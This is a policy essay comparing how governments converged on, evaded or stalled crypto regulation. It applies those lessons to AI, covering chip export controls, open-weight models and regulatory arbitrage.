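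If an issuer under New York supervision grows from $9 billion of tokens to $11 billion, it has 360 days to move to joint federal and state supervision. Otherwise it must stop issuing new tokens until it is back under the limit, unless federal regulators grant a waiver. States can therefore compete on speed, fees and expertise, but they have much less room to compete by lowering standards. This partly addresses the complaint about exported risk, because officials accountable to the whole country can reject a lax state's rules.

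The American and European stablecoin laws both require full reserves and redemption at face value, and both forbid issuers to pay interest. But an issuer could satisfy the American law with reserves almost entirely in government debt, while the European law, MiCA, requires at least 30 percent in bank deposits, or 60 percent for the largest issuers. A company that wants to sell one token in both places has to design its reserve around the stricter rule or keep a separate pool for Europe.

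The law on trading is much further behind. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act would divide authority over tokens between the SEC and the CFTC. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2025 by 294 votes to 134, and the Senate Banking Committee approved its version in May 2026 with the support of two Democrats (Long, 2026). Fortune (2026) described the bill as potentially the most comprehensive financial reform in decades and noted that the industry had nearly $200 million to spend on the 2026 elections.

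The bill then stalled. Steptoe attributes the delay mainly to disputes over whether customers could earn deposit-like rewards on their tokens and over ethics rules, on which talks failed in July. EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) reports that on 15 September the Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to begin considering the bill, which needed 60 votes to proceed.

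The Senate had not passed the CLARITY Act by the start of December 2026, and the bill expires on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. In *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, Daodu (2026) thinks passage before the deadline is unlikely and a Democratic rewrite more probable. That seems right, since supporters would need eleven more votes in a few weeks.

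The CFTC planned to write crypto rules whether or not the bill passed, according to *Cloture Filed on Clarity Act Motion to Proceed* (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2026). Exchanges may therefore get rules soon, but those rules would be less permanent than a statute.

### Did the failures of 2022 produce a consensus?

One popular explanation for the common rules is that governments reached a consensus after the failures of 2022. TerraUSD, a stablecoin with no proper reserve, collapsed that May. Several crypto lenders then failed, and FTX went bankrupt in November.

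FTX's collapse doesn't explain most of these rules, because work on them had already begun. FATF extended its standard to crypto in 2018. The European Commission proposed MiCA in September 2020, and negotiators agreed on its main terms in June 2022, before FTX failed. Legge's *48 Countries Pledge to Collaborate on Crypto Tax Crackdown* reports that the G20 asked for the tax framework in April 2021. The G20 received it a month before FTX's bankruptcy. The Basel Committee first consulted on bank capital rules in 2021.

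Facebook's 2019 plan for a stablecoin, later called Diem, probably did more than any bankruptcy to start Europe's work on crypto rules. A private currency available to more than two billion people worried central banks in a way that bitcoin hadn't.

The failures may have persuaded governments to adopt rules they had already drafted. The number of travel-rule laws more than doubled after 2023, and commitments to the tax framework rose from 48 to 76. The Financial Stability Board also published its global framework for crypto in July 2023. But international standards usually take several years to reach national law, so many of these countries would have acted anyway. I think the failures sped up adoption somewhat but had very little effect on the content of the rules.

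The crypto failures also led governments in different directions. FedFin noted that regulators believed the failures had not endangered the wider financial system because banks had little to do with crypto. For a time that belief supported keeping banks and crypto apart, and in January 2023 the Fed rejected Custodia's application. By 2025 the US government was inviting banks to issue stablecoins. Meanwhile, the number of countries reporting a full or partial ban in FATF's surveys rose from 16 in 2023 to 33 in 2026.

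Countries agree on only some crypto rules. FATF sees them converging on restricting payment with tokens while licensing and supervising other crypto business. The United States is a large exception to this pattern, because Congress has just written a law for tokens designed for payments.

### The same law, enforced differently

Some of the variation is deliberate. IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, has 18 recommendations for crypto markets and allows its members "outcomes-based flexibility" in putting them into national rules. Two regulators can therefore follow the same recommendation but impose quite different duties.

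Many jurisdictions have passed the travel rule into law but not yet enforced it. Of the 91 with a law, 55 had not yet issued a finding or taken any action against a company over it. Only 36 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network had done so. FATF points out that many of the laws are recent and that supervisors may be helping companies to comply before punishing them. That is reasonable for a law passed in 2025, but it is a weak excuse for the 35 jurisdictions that already had one in 2023.

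Governments also rate themselves generously in FATF's survey, and nobody has checked their answers. When FATF's assessors did their own checks, they found that only 43 of 149 jurisdictions met or mostly met the standard on customer checks and the travel rule. Some of those assessments are several years old and will have missed new laws, so the real number is probably higher, but it would have to more than double to match the survey.

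Licensing has a similar gap. In the 2026 survey, 95 jurisdictions required crypto companies to have a licence or registration, but only 76 had ever issued one, the same number as in 2025. Forty-four jurisdictions said their safeguards covered decentralised finance, but only four required a licence or registration for it, and two had granted one.

Weak enforcement in one country makes the rules less effective in others. FATF describes offshore exchanges that advise customers to hide their location or give false information. Others pose as ordinary customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges, then use those accounts to trade for their own clients. A supervisor in a strict country may not know that one of a licensed exchange's many retail customers is actually an unlicensed exchange. FATF's standard only requires countries to license companies located there, but 39 of 114 jurisdictions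 with licensing rules also require licenses for some companies based abroad.

The OECD's older exchange of bank data is the best guide to what to expect from well-organised cooperation. Assessors found that 97 percent of 118 jurisdictions had adequate laws, or nearly so. When they checked how the system worked in practice, 68 of 108 jurisdictions were on track, 19 needed substantial improvement and 21 had fundamental deficiencies. The jurisdictions in that first round had had years of training and peer review, and each had a financial interest in the data. Crypto tax reporting starts in 2027 with many of the same members, and the same forum will check them. But the data will come from crypto exchanges, some of which have moved country more than once to avoid supervision.

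## Which conditions went with convergence, arbitrage and paralysis

Some crypto rules have spread to dozens of countries while others have stalled, and some businesses moved when the rules changed while others stayed put. Six conditions differ between these cases and might explain the results:

- whether an outside body can penalise a jurisdiction that holds out
- whether the rule is a statute or something an agency issued
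- whether an independent court can annul it
- whether the agencies involved have opposed mandates
- whether the activity is cheap to move
- whether a place within easy reach lawfully accepts it

The table codes each layer of a country's crypto policy separately, because the layers can differ. FATF lists Ethiopia as prohibiting crypto, for example, although the country has issued permits to bitcoin miners.

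| Case and layer | Outside penalty | Statute | Court can annul | Opposed agencies | Cheap to move | Lawful outlet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, bank access | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Court annulled the bar |
| India, trading | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Paralysis; trading moved abroad |
| China, trading | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Steady tightening; exchanges moved abroad |
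| China, mining | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Arbitrage |
| Switzerland, new licences | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Paralysis by the three-year test |
| New York, exchanges | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Firms dropped customers but did not move |
| Wyoming, crypto banks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | n/a | Only a handful of banks |
| United States, trading | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whiplash; no statute yet |
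| United States, stablecoins | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Law close to Europe's on the main duties |
| European Union, licences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| Laundering standard | Yes | Varies | Varies | Varies | Yes | Yes | Laws converged; enforcement lags |
| Bank capital standard | No | Varies | Varies | Varies | Partly | Yes | Largest members held out |
| Tax reporting | Partly | Varies | Varies | Varies | Yes | Yes | Wide commitment; data due from 2027 |

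Several of these codes are debatable. India's agencies are coded "partly" because the Reserve Bank wants a ban while the financial intelligence unit registers exchanges. But by September 2026 the finance ministry also opposed a licensing law, so the agencies were less divided than that code suggests. In China, the split over mining was between Beijing and provinces that liked the revenue.

Swiss courts can overturn a supervisor's decision but must apply federal statutes, even unconstitutional ones. New York's licence is a formal regulation, which is much stronger than a notice but still not a statute. Wyoming is not coded for an outlet because it was trying to become one itself. Its outside body is the Federal Reserve, which could refuse accounts to Wyoming's banks. Tax reporting is coded "partly" because a country that stays out loses only data.

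### Who can undo a notice

The Reserve Bank of India's 2018 circular and China's trading notices both cut crypto businesses off from the banks without a legislative vote. India's Supreme Court annulled the circular, whereas China has only tightened its policy. The lack of a statute therefore predicts a reversal only where someone is able and willing to undo the measure, and in China no independent court could.

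A change of leadership can have the same effect as a court ruling. The SEC dropped much of its crypto policy in early 2025 because a new president had taken office. Governments can also roll back statutes, as El Salvador did with its bitcoin law when it needed an IMF loan.

China wavered on its mining policy in 2019 but never on its trading policy, which took the same legal form. The most likely reason is that some provinces were earning money from miners.

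India and China differ in much more than their courts. In a master's thesis, *Governmental Response to Bitcoin*, Horban (2020) sorted 172 economies by whether they banned crypto, recognised it or stayed neutral in 2018, and found that more democratic countries were less likely to ban it. Democracies also tend to have independent courts, so a comparison of countries could mistake the effect of elections for the effect of courts. In India, though, the courts' role is clear, because the elected government was still planning a ban a year after judges struck down the circular.

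### What a holdout loses

Anti-money-laundering rules have spread much further than bank capital rules, although international bodies wrote both. This is partly because the travel rule, which is an anti-laundering rule, is more than three years older than the capital standard. When the travel rule was about as old as the capital standard is now, only 35 jurisdictions had passed it into law.

FATF has kept the travel rule through seven progress reports despite resistance, whereas resistance has already led the Basel Committee to start reviewing its standard.

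The difference probably comes from who imposes the penalty. Foreign banks penalize countries on FATF's grey list, and a listed country's government can't negotiate with all of them. No one similarly penalizes countries that depart from the capital standard. If American regulators let their banks hold bitcoin with less capital, foreign banks have no reason to avoid those banks and may well ask their own regulators for the same treatment.

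Lobbying is another possible explanation. FIA's *BCBS Cryptoasset Exposures Standard* (2025), a letter from several financial trade associations, asked the Basel Committee in August 2025 to pause the standard and consider redesigning it. By the end of October, global regulators were discussing an overhaul after what Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Surge Prompts Review of New Global Bank Crypto Rules* (2025) called a "US-led pushback". PYMNTS's *US Seeks Review of Basel Committee Rules on Banks’ Crypto Holdings* reported that the European Central Bank wanted to apply the standard first and review it later. The committee then agreed to speed up its review.

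The lobbying clearly mattered, but it succeeded against a standard that large countries could ignore with little consequence. Campaigners had less success against the European Union's rules. *Into the ether or the state?* (Kellerman and Seddon, 2024) reports that in 2022 more than 2,000 members of Germany's decentralised-finance community signed a letter criticising parts of MiCA and of the European travel rule. The Union adopted both. The signatories had far less influence than a coalition representing large banks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

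An outside penalty also affects only the part of policy it covers. FATF's assessors rated China largely compliant on crypto in 2020 and India in 2024, even though China prohibits exchanges and India registers them. FATF's pressure may have improved India's anti-money-laundering controls, but it has not helped settle whether India should license exchanges.

Banning crypto isn't an easy way to satisfy FATF, either. Assessors have graded 22 of the 33 jurisdictions that fully or partly ban it and found six (27 percent) largely compliant, compared with 36 percent of all the other jurisdictions they graded. FATF's summary reports no progress in enforcing bans, but its main text shows 16 of 21 countries with full bans acting against illegal operators, up from 9 of 17 a year earlier.

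American stablecoin law is an exception to the pattern. Congress adopted reserve and redemption rules much like Europe's, although no outside body could penalise the United States for refusing. Holzinger and Knill count independent problem-solving among the causes of convergence. It fits here because a stablecoin without proper reserves can collapse in any country, and full reserves are the obvious remedy.

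### What moved, and what only looked cheap to move

Every case of arbitrage in the table had at least a partial lawful outlet. Ease of moving seems to matter less. Mining machines are heavy and need a power supply, yet mining provides the clearest evidence of relocation. A crypto exchange can move its headquarters much more easily, but hardly any exchange moved because of New York's licence, since the requirement depended on where customers lived.

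Europe's stablecoin rules can be studied more closely because exchanges withdrew one token on a known date. In *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?*, Borri and Shakhnov (2026) studied 14 exchanges for 15 days before and after 1 April 2025, just after several had stopped offering Tether's token to European customers. They compared four exchanges that get more than a tenth of their web visitors from the European Union with ten that don't.

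Trading in Tether's token fell by about 20 percent on the four European-facing exchanges relative to the other ten. Trading in USDC, a rival dollar stablecoin with European authorisation, did not change significantly by the same measure. Across all 14 exchanges, USDC's share of trading in the two tokens rose only from 17.7 to 18.2 percent. The rules therefore reduced trading in Tether's token where exchanges complied but hardly affected the market as a whole.

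This is consistent with arbitrage but doesn't prove it. The data record which exchange handled a trade, not where the customer lived, so some Europeans may have stopped trading the token instead of going elsewhere. The four exchanges also serve many Americans. Binance is counted among the ten even though it too withdrew the token for Europeans, which probably makes the measured effect too small.

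In July 2017 the SEC published a report concluding that tokens sold by an online investment group called The DAO were securities, and hinted that many others were too. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) counted token sales in eight world regions each month from 2014 to 2021. After the SEC's report, Europe gained about 14 more sales a month than the other regions. The paper doesn't make a strong causal claim, and there are good reasons for caution.

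China banned token sales only two months after the SEC's report, so an average over the following four years can't separate the effects of the two events. The main calculation adjusts for a worldwide boom by subtracting the same number of sales from every region. But if Europe was already a popular base, a boom would have added more sales there even if no issuer had moved. Some issuers surely chose Zug over California, but the study can't show how many.

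These cases suggest that it matters which part of a business a government can reach. Werbach (2023) argues in *Digital Asset Regulation* that most supposedly decentralised systems still depend on intermediaries, which governments can regulate.

### Where a law never arrives

Disagreement between agencies is the obvious explanation for paralysis, and the American case seems to support it. Kellerman and Seddon used official records, old web forums and 11 interviews to compare whether the industry wanted rules and whether the state was willing to supply them in the European Union, the United States, Japan and Britain. In Japan and Europe, officials offered rules fairly early and companies came to welcome them. American companies such as Coinbase were asking for federal rules by about 2014, but the SEC and CFTC disagreed about what a token was and mostly issued warnings or brought cases.

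Conflict between agencies helps to explain the lost decade in the US, but not the Senate's failure to take up the trading bill in 2026. By then the SEC and CFTC had issued a joint interpretation, and senators were arguing about ethics rules and rewards for customers. Switzerland fits this explanation even less well, because it met the test for paralysis without any serious conflict between agencies.

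On the layers where they stalled, India, Switzerland and the United States all needed a legislature to act, and no outside body could penalise them for waiting. China and New York faced no outside penalty either, but their agencies could act alone. The European Union is an exception. It had to work through legislators and 27 governments with no outside push, yet it finished in under three years. Alarm at Facebook's planned currency may have pushed it to act as a deadline would have.

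### Nigeria and Pakistan

Nigeria and Pakistan were held out when the pattern was drawn up, so they can be used to test it. Nigeria's central bank told banks in February 2021 to stop serving crypto businesses. Like India in 2018, Nigeria had a central bank notice, courts that could annul it and crypto that people could easily trade outside the banks. It also had a securities regulator that wanted to license the industry. The pattern predicts that trading would escape the ban, licensing would stall and a court might well strike down the notice.

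Users and exchanges got around the ban on crypto banking transactions by turning to vouchers and direct trades between individuals, according to AELEX's *CBN lifts ban on crypto banking transactions*. Much of this wasn't arbitrage, because a trade between two Nigerians doesn't move anything abroad. Licensing also stalled. The International Bar Association's *An overview of Nigeria’s dynamic cryptocurrency regulatory landscape* concludes that the central bank's dislike of crypto helped keep the securities regulator's rules from taking effect.

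The prediction about the courts was wrong. The central bank withdrew its own ban in December 2023, after a new government took office. Banks may now open accounts for crypto firms and settle their payments, but they still can't hold or trade crypto themselves, according to PwC's *CBN Guidelines on Operations of Bank Accounts for Virtual Assets Service Providers*.

Outside pressure may have helped. Templars' *Navigating the Regulatory Headwinds for Crypto Exchanges in Nigeria* (2024) describes how a May 2022 law put crypto firms under anti-money-laundering rules. FATF then put Nigeria on its grey list in February 2023. But FATF accepts bans, so its pressure gave Nigeria a reason either to supervise crypto or to suppress it properly, and the government still had to choose.

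Pakistan's central bank barred banks from crypto in April 2018, the same month as India's did. The ban lasted eight years. In March 2026, parliament passed a Virtual Assets Act that created a licensing authority. In April the central bank let banks open accounts for licensed firms, according to Arab News' *Pakistan cenbank opens formal banking to licensed virtual asset service providers* (2026).

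Pakistan is a more serious problem for the pattern. It was on FATF's grey list from June 2018 to October 2022, and left with the banking ban still in place. Neither its courts nor the cost of moving crypto trading changed much between 2018 and 2026, so they can't explain why its policy changed when it did. At best, the six conditions identify policies that could break, without showing when they will.

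### Prices, politics and capital controls

Crypto prices may explain some of the timing. China tightened its rules during the booms of 2013, 2017 and 2021, and Nigeria's ban also came during a boom. High prices draw in inexperienced savers and alarm officials. But the United States loosened its rules in 2025, when prices were also high. Prices also rise everywhere at once, so they can't explain why China and Switzerland responded differently.

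Changes in American policy are a stronger rival explanation for recent events. The United States turned towards crypto in 2025, before the Basel review and Pakistan's new law, and other governments may simply have followed. But that turn can't explain Nigeria's decision to lift its ban, which came thirteen months before Donald Trump returned to office.

Lobbying also played a part in Pakistan. Officials had met Binance and other large exchanges before the change, according to IntelliNews' *Pakistan lifts crypto banking ban, opens accounts to licensed exchanges* (2026). The News' *SBP opens banking access for licensed virtual asset providers* mentions hopes of attracting foreign capital, which would have given the government its own reason to agree. The industry's demands also change over time. Kellerman and Seddon describe the Bitcoin Foundation, an early American advocacy group, threatening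 to leave the country if the government regulated bitcoin. Within a few years, large American exchanges were asking for regulation.

Capital controls are the most serious rival explanation. A central bank that fixes its exchange rate and also wants to set its own interest rates has to limit how much money crosses the border, and people can use crypto to get around those limits. Ba and Şen (2024) argue in *Explaining variation in national cryptocurrency regulation* that governments in this position have the strongest motive to ban crypto, and that democracies are less likely to ban it.

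*Cryptocurrency Regulations* (Shirakawa and Korwatanasakul, 2020) seems to contradict them. Using 2018 policies in 124 countries, it found that more effective governments had less restrictive rules, while openness to capital flows made no significant difference. But it counted countries with no crypto rules as fully liberal, which Horban criticises. In its wider list of 218 countries, 135 fell into that liberal group and only 22 had bans. The result therefore largely reflects which governments had started regulating by 2018, and is weak evidence against an explanation of bans.

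Nigeria fits Ba and Şen's argument well. Its central bank let the naira float more freely in June 2023 and allowed banks to serve crypto firms again six months later. When the naira kept falling, officials blamed Binance and detained two of its executives in February 2024. India and Pakistan fit less well. Both restrict capital flows, but India never banned crypto and Pakistan has now legalised it. Capital controls are probably better at explaining why some central banks want a ban than whether the ban lasts.

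### Thirteen rows and sixty-four combinations

Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only 13 rows, so many different patterns would fit the cases. The rows aren't independent, because India, China and the United States each supply more than one. Anyone coding them also already knows how they turned out. Kellerman and Seddon acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, which uses deliberately chosen financial centres, and suggest that random selection would ideally address it.

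The main cases are also more dramatic than most, since a typical country has probably never had a constitutional case about crypto or lost a mining industry. Of the 144 jurisdictions that described their approach to FATF in 2026, 95 permitted crypto and 16 hadn't decided, which leaves full and partial bans in a clear minority. The Atlantic Council's *Cryptocurrency Regulation Tracker* classed crypto as mostly legal in 45 of the 75 countries it covers, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists.

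The number of undecided countries fell from 29 to 16 in a year, but 19 fewer countries answered the question, which could account for the whole fall.

Nigeria and Pakistan also pose a selection problem, because they attracted attention by reversing their policies. Their cases can show that a ban may be lifted without a court ruling, but not how often bans survive. Bangladesh, Egypt, Morocco and Saudi Arabia still report full bans and would make a fairer test. If courts in some of those countries could annul the ban but have not been persuaded to, India's 2020 ruling may have depended more on one well-argued case than on the existence of judicial review.

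## Where AI differs from crypto as a thing to regulate

Governments usually controlled crypto businesses through their bank accounts. AI companies depend on advanced chips, data centers and ways to reach customers, and a handful of firms in a few countries supply most of these, which gives governments other points of control. But anyone can easily copy a published AI model. The six conditions therefore lead to different conclusions for AI hardware and for the models that run on it.

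### What an AI company can't do without

| Chokepoint | Who can control it | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | United States, helped by Taiwan and the Netherlands | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, Chinese-made chips |
| Data centres | The host country and the operator's home country | Building or renting somewhere else |
| Cloud services | Mostly the United States | Chinese and smaller local providers |
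| App stores | United States, and each country for its own users | Websites and direct downloads |
| Frontier developers | United States and China | Published models, foreign providers |

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The U.S. government applies its export rules to chips made abroad with American technology, so the rules cover chips shipped from Taiwan.

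China has its own supplier in Huawei, but the research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China also gets chips by smuggling. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's computing power. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving.

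Two governments can claim authority over a data centre, one because the building is on its territory and the other because the operator is one of its companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the total value. The true share could be higher, since projects with no identifiable operator made up another 36 percent of the value. A data centre built to make a country independent of the United States may therefore be run by a company under US authority.

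Cloud services are AI's closest equivalent to bank accounts. A cloud company knows who its customers are, keeps records and can close an account. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

App stores give smaller countries some control over AI. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy after the privacy regulator questioned how it handled data. But DeepSeek had also published the underlying model, which Italians could still download.

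Any central bank can pressure its own country's banks, so India could cut exchanges off from rupee accounts without other countries' cooperation. India has no such power over the supply of advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that controls built into chips would concentrate power in a few chip-producing states, and that other countries already object to American dominance.

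### Three months behind and free to download

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anyone with a copy can remove its safety training, and the developer can't recall the copy or close the user's account.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer or its partners. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index of AI abilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

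That figure depends on when it is measured. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

If a government requires developers of closed models to block a dangerous use, it has, on these figures, three to seven months before people can download a similarly capable model and ignore the rule. A rule that applies before release would give the government some more time, because developers may reach these scores well before they release the model.

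Only the government of the country where a developer works can easily stop it from publishing. The best downloadable model was Chinese and 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American ban on publishing weights would therefore not have affected the best downloadable model, while a Chinese ban would have increased the lag to 177 days at most. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

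The hardware controls still have some use when a model's weights are open. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of fourteen H100s. A user who doesn't own a rack of these expensive chips has to rent one, and the cloud company can ask who the user is.

Most people will probably keep using hosted models because running their own is a chore, which is also why most crypto owners use exchanges. Regulating exchanges was nearly enough for crypto, because the damage from money laundering or tax evasion depends roughly on how much money escapes control. With AI, however, one competent attacker with a copy of a model could do serious harm even if everyone else complies.

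### Laboratories, training runs, products and users

People tend to use "leaving" to describe several different ways companies can respond to an AI law. These responses have very different costs, and one of them isn't regulatory arbitrage.

**Moving a laboratory** is the most expensive option. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers might move to countries with fewer restrictions, but it doesn't name any that have. Researchers' families and visas tie them to where they live, and the laboratory would leave behind nearby investors and other laboratories. A company would also gain little by moving if the law applies to anyone who serves local customers, as New York's crypto licence does.

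**Moving a training run** is cheaper, since the staff can stay at home and send code and data to chips in another country. It resembles bitcoin mining in this respect. Chinese companies have had a strong reason to do it. Since November 2023 a company headquartered in China has needed an American licence to acquire advanced chips, even for a subsidiary elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, confirms this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But the company could rent the same chips in somebody else's data centre, which Epoch AI described in April 2026 as generally permitted.

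This is the clearest case of arbitrage in AI so far, and the US has responded much as China did to crypto exchanges that moved abroad. In November 2026, BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required licences to supply chips to overseas data centres that rent significant amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion.

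A company might also move a training run to escape copyright or privacy law. In 2025, Getty Images dropped its main claim about training from its British lawsuit against Stability AI because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. Once a model is trained, it can be moved anywhere. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) discusses what European regulators should do about a local firm that adapts a model whose original developer probably broke EU privacy law.

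**Withholding a product** loses the company sales and deprives its customers of a service, but it doesn't move any activity to another jurisdiction, so it isn't arbitrage. Kraken did this when it stopped serving New Yorkers. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold report that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. That explanation may be true, but a company that is behind schedule also has an incentive to blame the regulator.

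**Serving users from abroad** is the easiest option, because a model in Virginia can answer a question from Vienna almost as quickly as one in Frankfurt. Governments have anticipated this, and the EU's AI Act can apply to a foreign provider if people in the Union use its system's output. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes a possible way around this rule, in which a person acts as an intermediary between the system and the customer. If a clerk outside the Union reads an AI system's score and sends her own recommendation to a bank in Frankfurt, the bank can argue that it is using her work and not the system's.

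A local fine is hard to enforce against a foreign company with no local staff, assets or revenue. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines the measures a government could impose on running models, such as customer checks and limits on use. It finds that none reaches a foreign provider that doesn't sell into the country, or a state that runs a model on its own machines.

### The six conditions, applied twice

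| Condition | Chip exports | Duties on AI developers and users |
|---|---|---|
| Outside penalty | Yes, from the United States | No |
| Statute | Agency rules under a broad statute | Varies |
| Court can annul | Hardly | Yes, in most democracies |
| Opposed agencies | Partly | Partly |
| Cheap to move | Yes if renting | Products yes, laboratories no |
| Lawful outlet | Shrinking | Yes |

BIS says it will watch for countries that undermine American chip controls by tolerating evasion of the November rule, and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licences or a lower status in the export-control system. For a country building data centres, that is a worse threat than FATF's grey list. It is also less dependable, because a single government makes the threat and can give it up in a negotiation.

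The threat also has nothing to do with AI safety, so Malaysia could abandon every duty on AI developers without losing any chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes supplying the newest chips only to companies that accept oversight, including notifying the government before a frontier training run and sharing safety test results. This would create the outside penalty that AI regulation lacks, but Washington would have to risk losing chip sales over another country's safety rules.

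U.S. chip policy has already shifted back and forth between tighter and looser controls. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get approval for some chip sales to China. Ten months later, the bureau made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips.

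BIS can change course this quickly because it works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS used the act to impose the November rule without notice or public comment. The act also exempts export-control decisions from most of the court review that other American agencies' decisions face. A chip company is therefore much less likely than India's crypto exchanges to get a rule overturned, and has more to gain from lobbying the White House.

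Duties on developers more often come from legislatures, so they take longer to introduce and are harder to drop. But in May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the toughest duties on high-risk AI.

No AI agency wants to ban AI the way the Reserve Bank of India wants to ban crypto. Divisions over AI are mostly between levels of government. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, finds that American states lead on AI rules while the federal government takes a limited role, and that Chinese local governments do much of the experimenting under a more centralised system. There are also signs of friction in Washington. In its press release on the November rule, BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation.

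### Do AI regulators want the same thing?

Financial regulation may also be a misleading guide. Paech argues in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that after the 2008 crisis, financial supervisors could at least agree on the goal of stability. Digital regulators share no such goal, because governments make conflicting political choices about privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. Better technical standards can't settle those conflicts. He suggests binding cooperation where interests align and accepting differences elsewhere.

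The crypto record only partly supports him. The Basel Committee's capital rule was the international crypto standard most directly about stability, yet it spread less than the rules on money laundering and tax. A shared goal was therefore not enough, though it may have been necessary, since each body behind these rules had a narrow task that its members broadly accepted before they began drafting.

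Cyberattacks could give AI regulators a task like that. An attacker in one country can use a model from a second to shut down a hospital in a third, so every government benefits if developers everywhere test their models for hacking ability and report serious incidents. Money laundering crosses borders in a similar way. Finance may give regulators another task. Paech notes that the OECD and the Financial Stability Board have already named AI as a possible source of systemic risk, partly because banks that rely on the same few models may all sell at once.

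Preventing cyberattacks is a difficult shared goal because governments also want to carry them out. Intelligence agencies value a model that can break into foreign networks, and their governments may not want to tell rivals what it can do. Cooperation on testing and incident reports still seems possible among countries that already share intelligence, but it would not align rules on hiring software or labels for AI-generated pictures.

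*AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the incentives of governments and companies. In its model, companies either comply with a government's rule or evade it. If the government tolerates evasion, the result is arbitrage. If it pursues evaders abroad, companies may have to build a separate product for that country or leave, which is fragmentation. Governments can reduce both problems by agreeing on rules with similar countries, so Lancieri and colleagues expect pressure to form clubs, though national rivalry works against this. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) adds that diverging rules also increase pressure to keep data inside each country.

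The November chip rule divides countries into groups, but these do not closely match groups of countries with similar AI laws. Singapore, a long-standing American security partner, is among the five countries newly subject to licence requirements. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This gives Singapore a reason to prefer American data-centre operators, whether or not it agrees with American AI policy.

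### Data protection and the early internet as guides

Data protection is the strongest alternative to crypto as a guide to AI rules. More than a hundred countries now have privacy laws, many of them modelled on Europe's. Countries can benefit from copying Europe because personal data can flow freely from the EU to those whose protection the European Commission judges adequate. Enforcement has been much weaker. Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator, which supervises many of the largest ones in Europe. If AI regulation follows the same pattern, national laws will grow alike on paper, companies will mostly stay in the countries that adopt them, and fines will be rare. The comparison's weak point is that the EU's AI Act offers no similar benefit to countries that copy it.

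Early internet law suggests that courts and intermediaries will matter more than new statutes. Werbach recalls Bill Clinton joking in 2000 that controlling the internet in China would be like nailing Jello to the wall. China then built a filtering system that did much of what Clinton thought impossible. In the United States, judges rather than legislators dealt with file-sharing services such as Napster, which let people copy music without paying.

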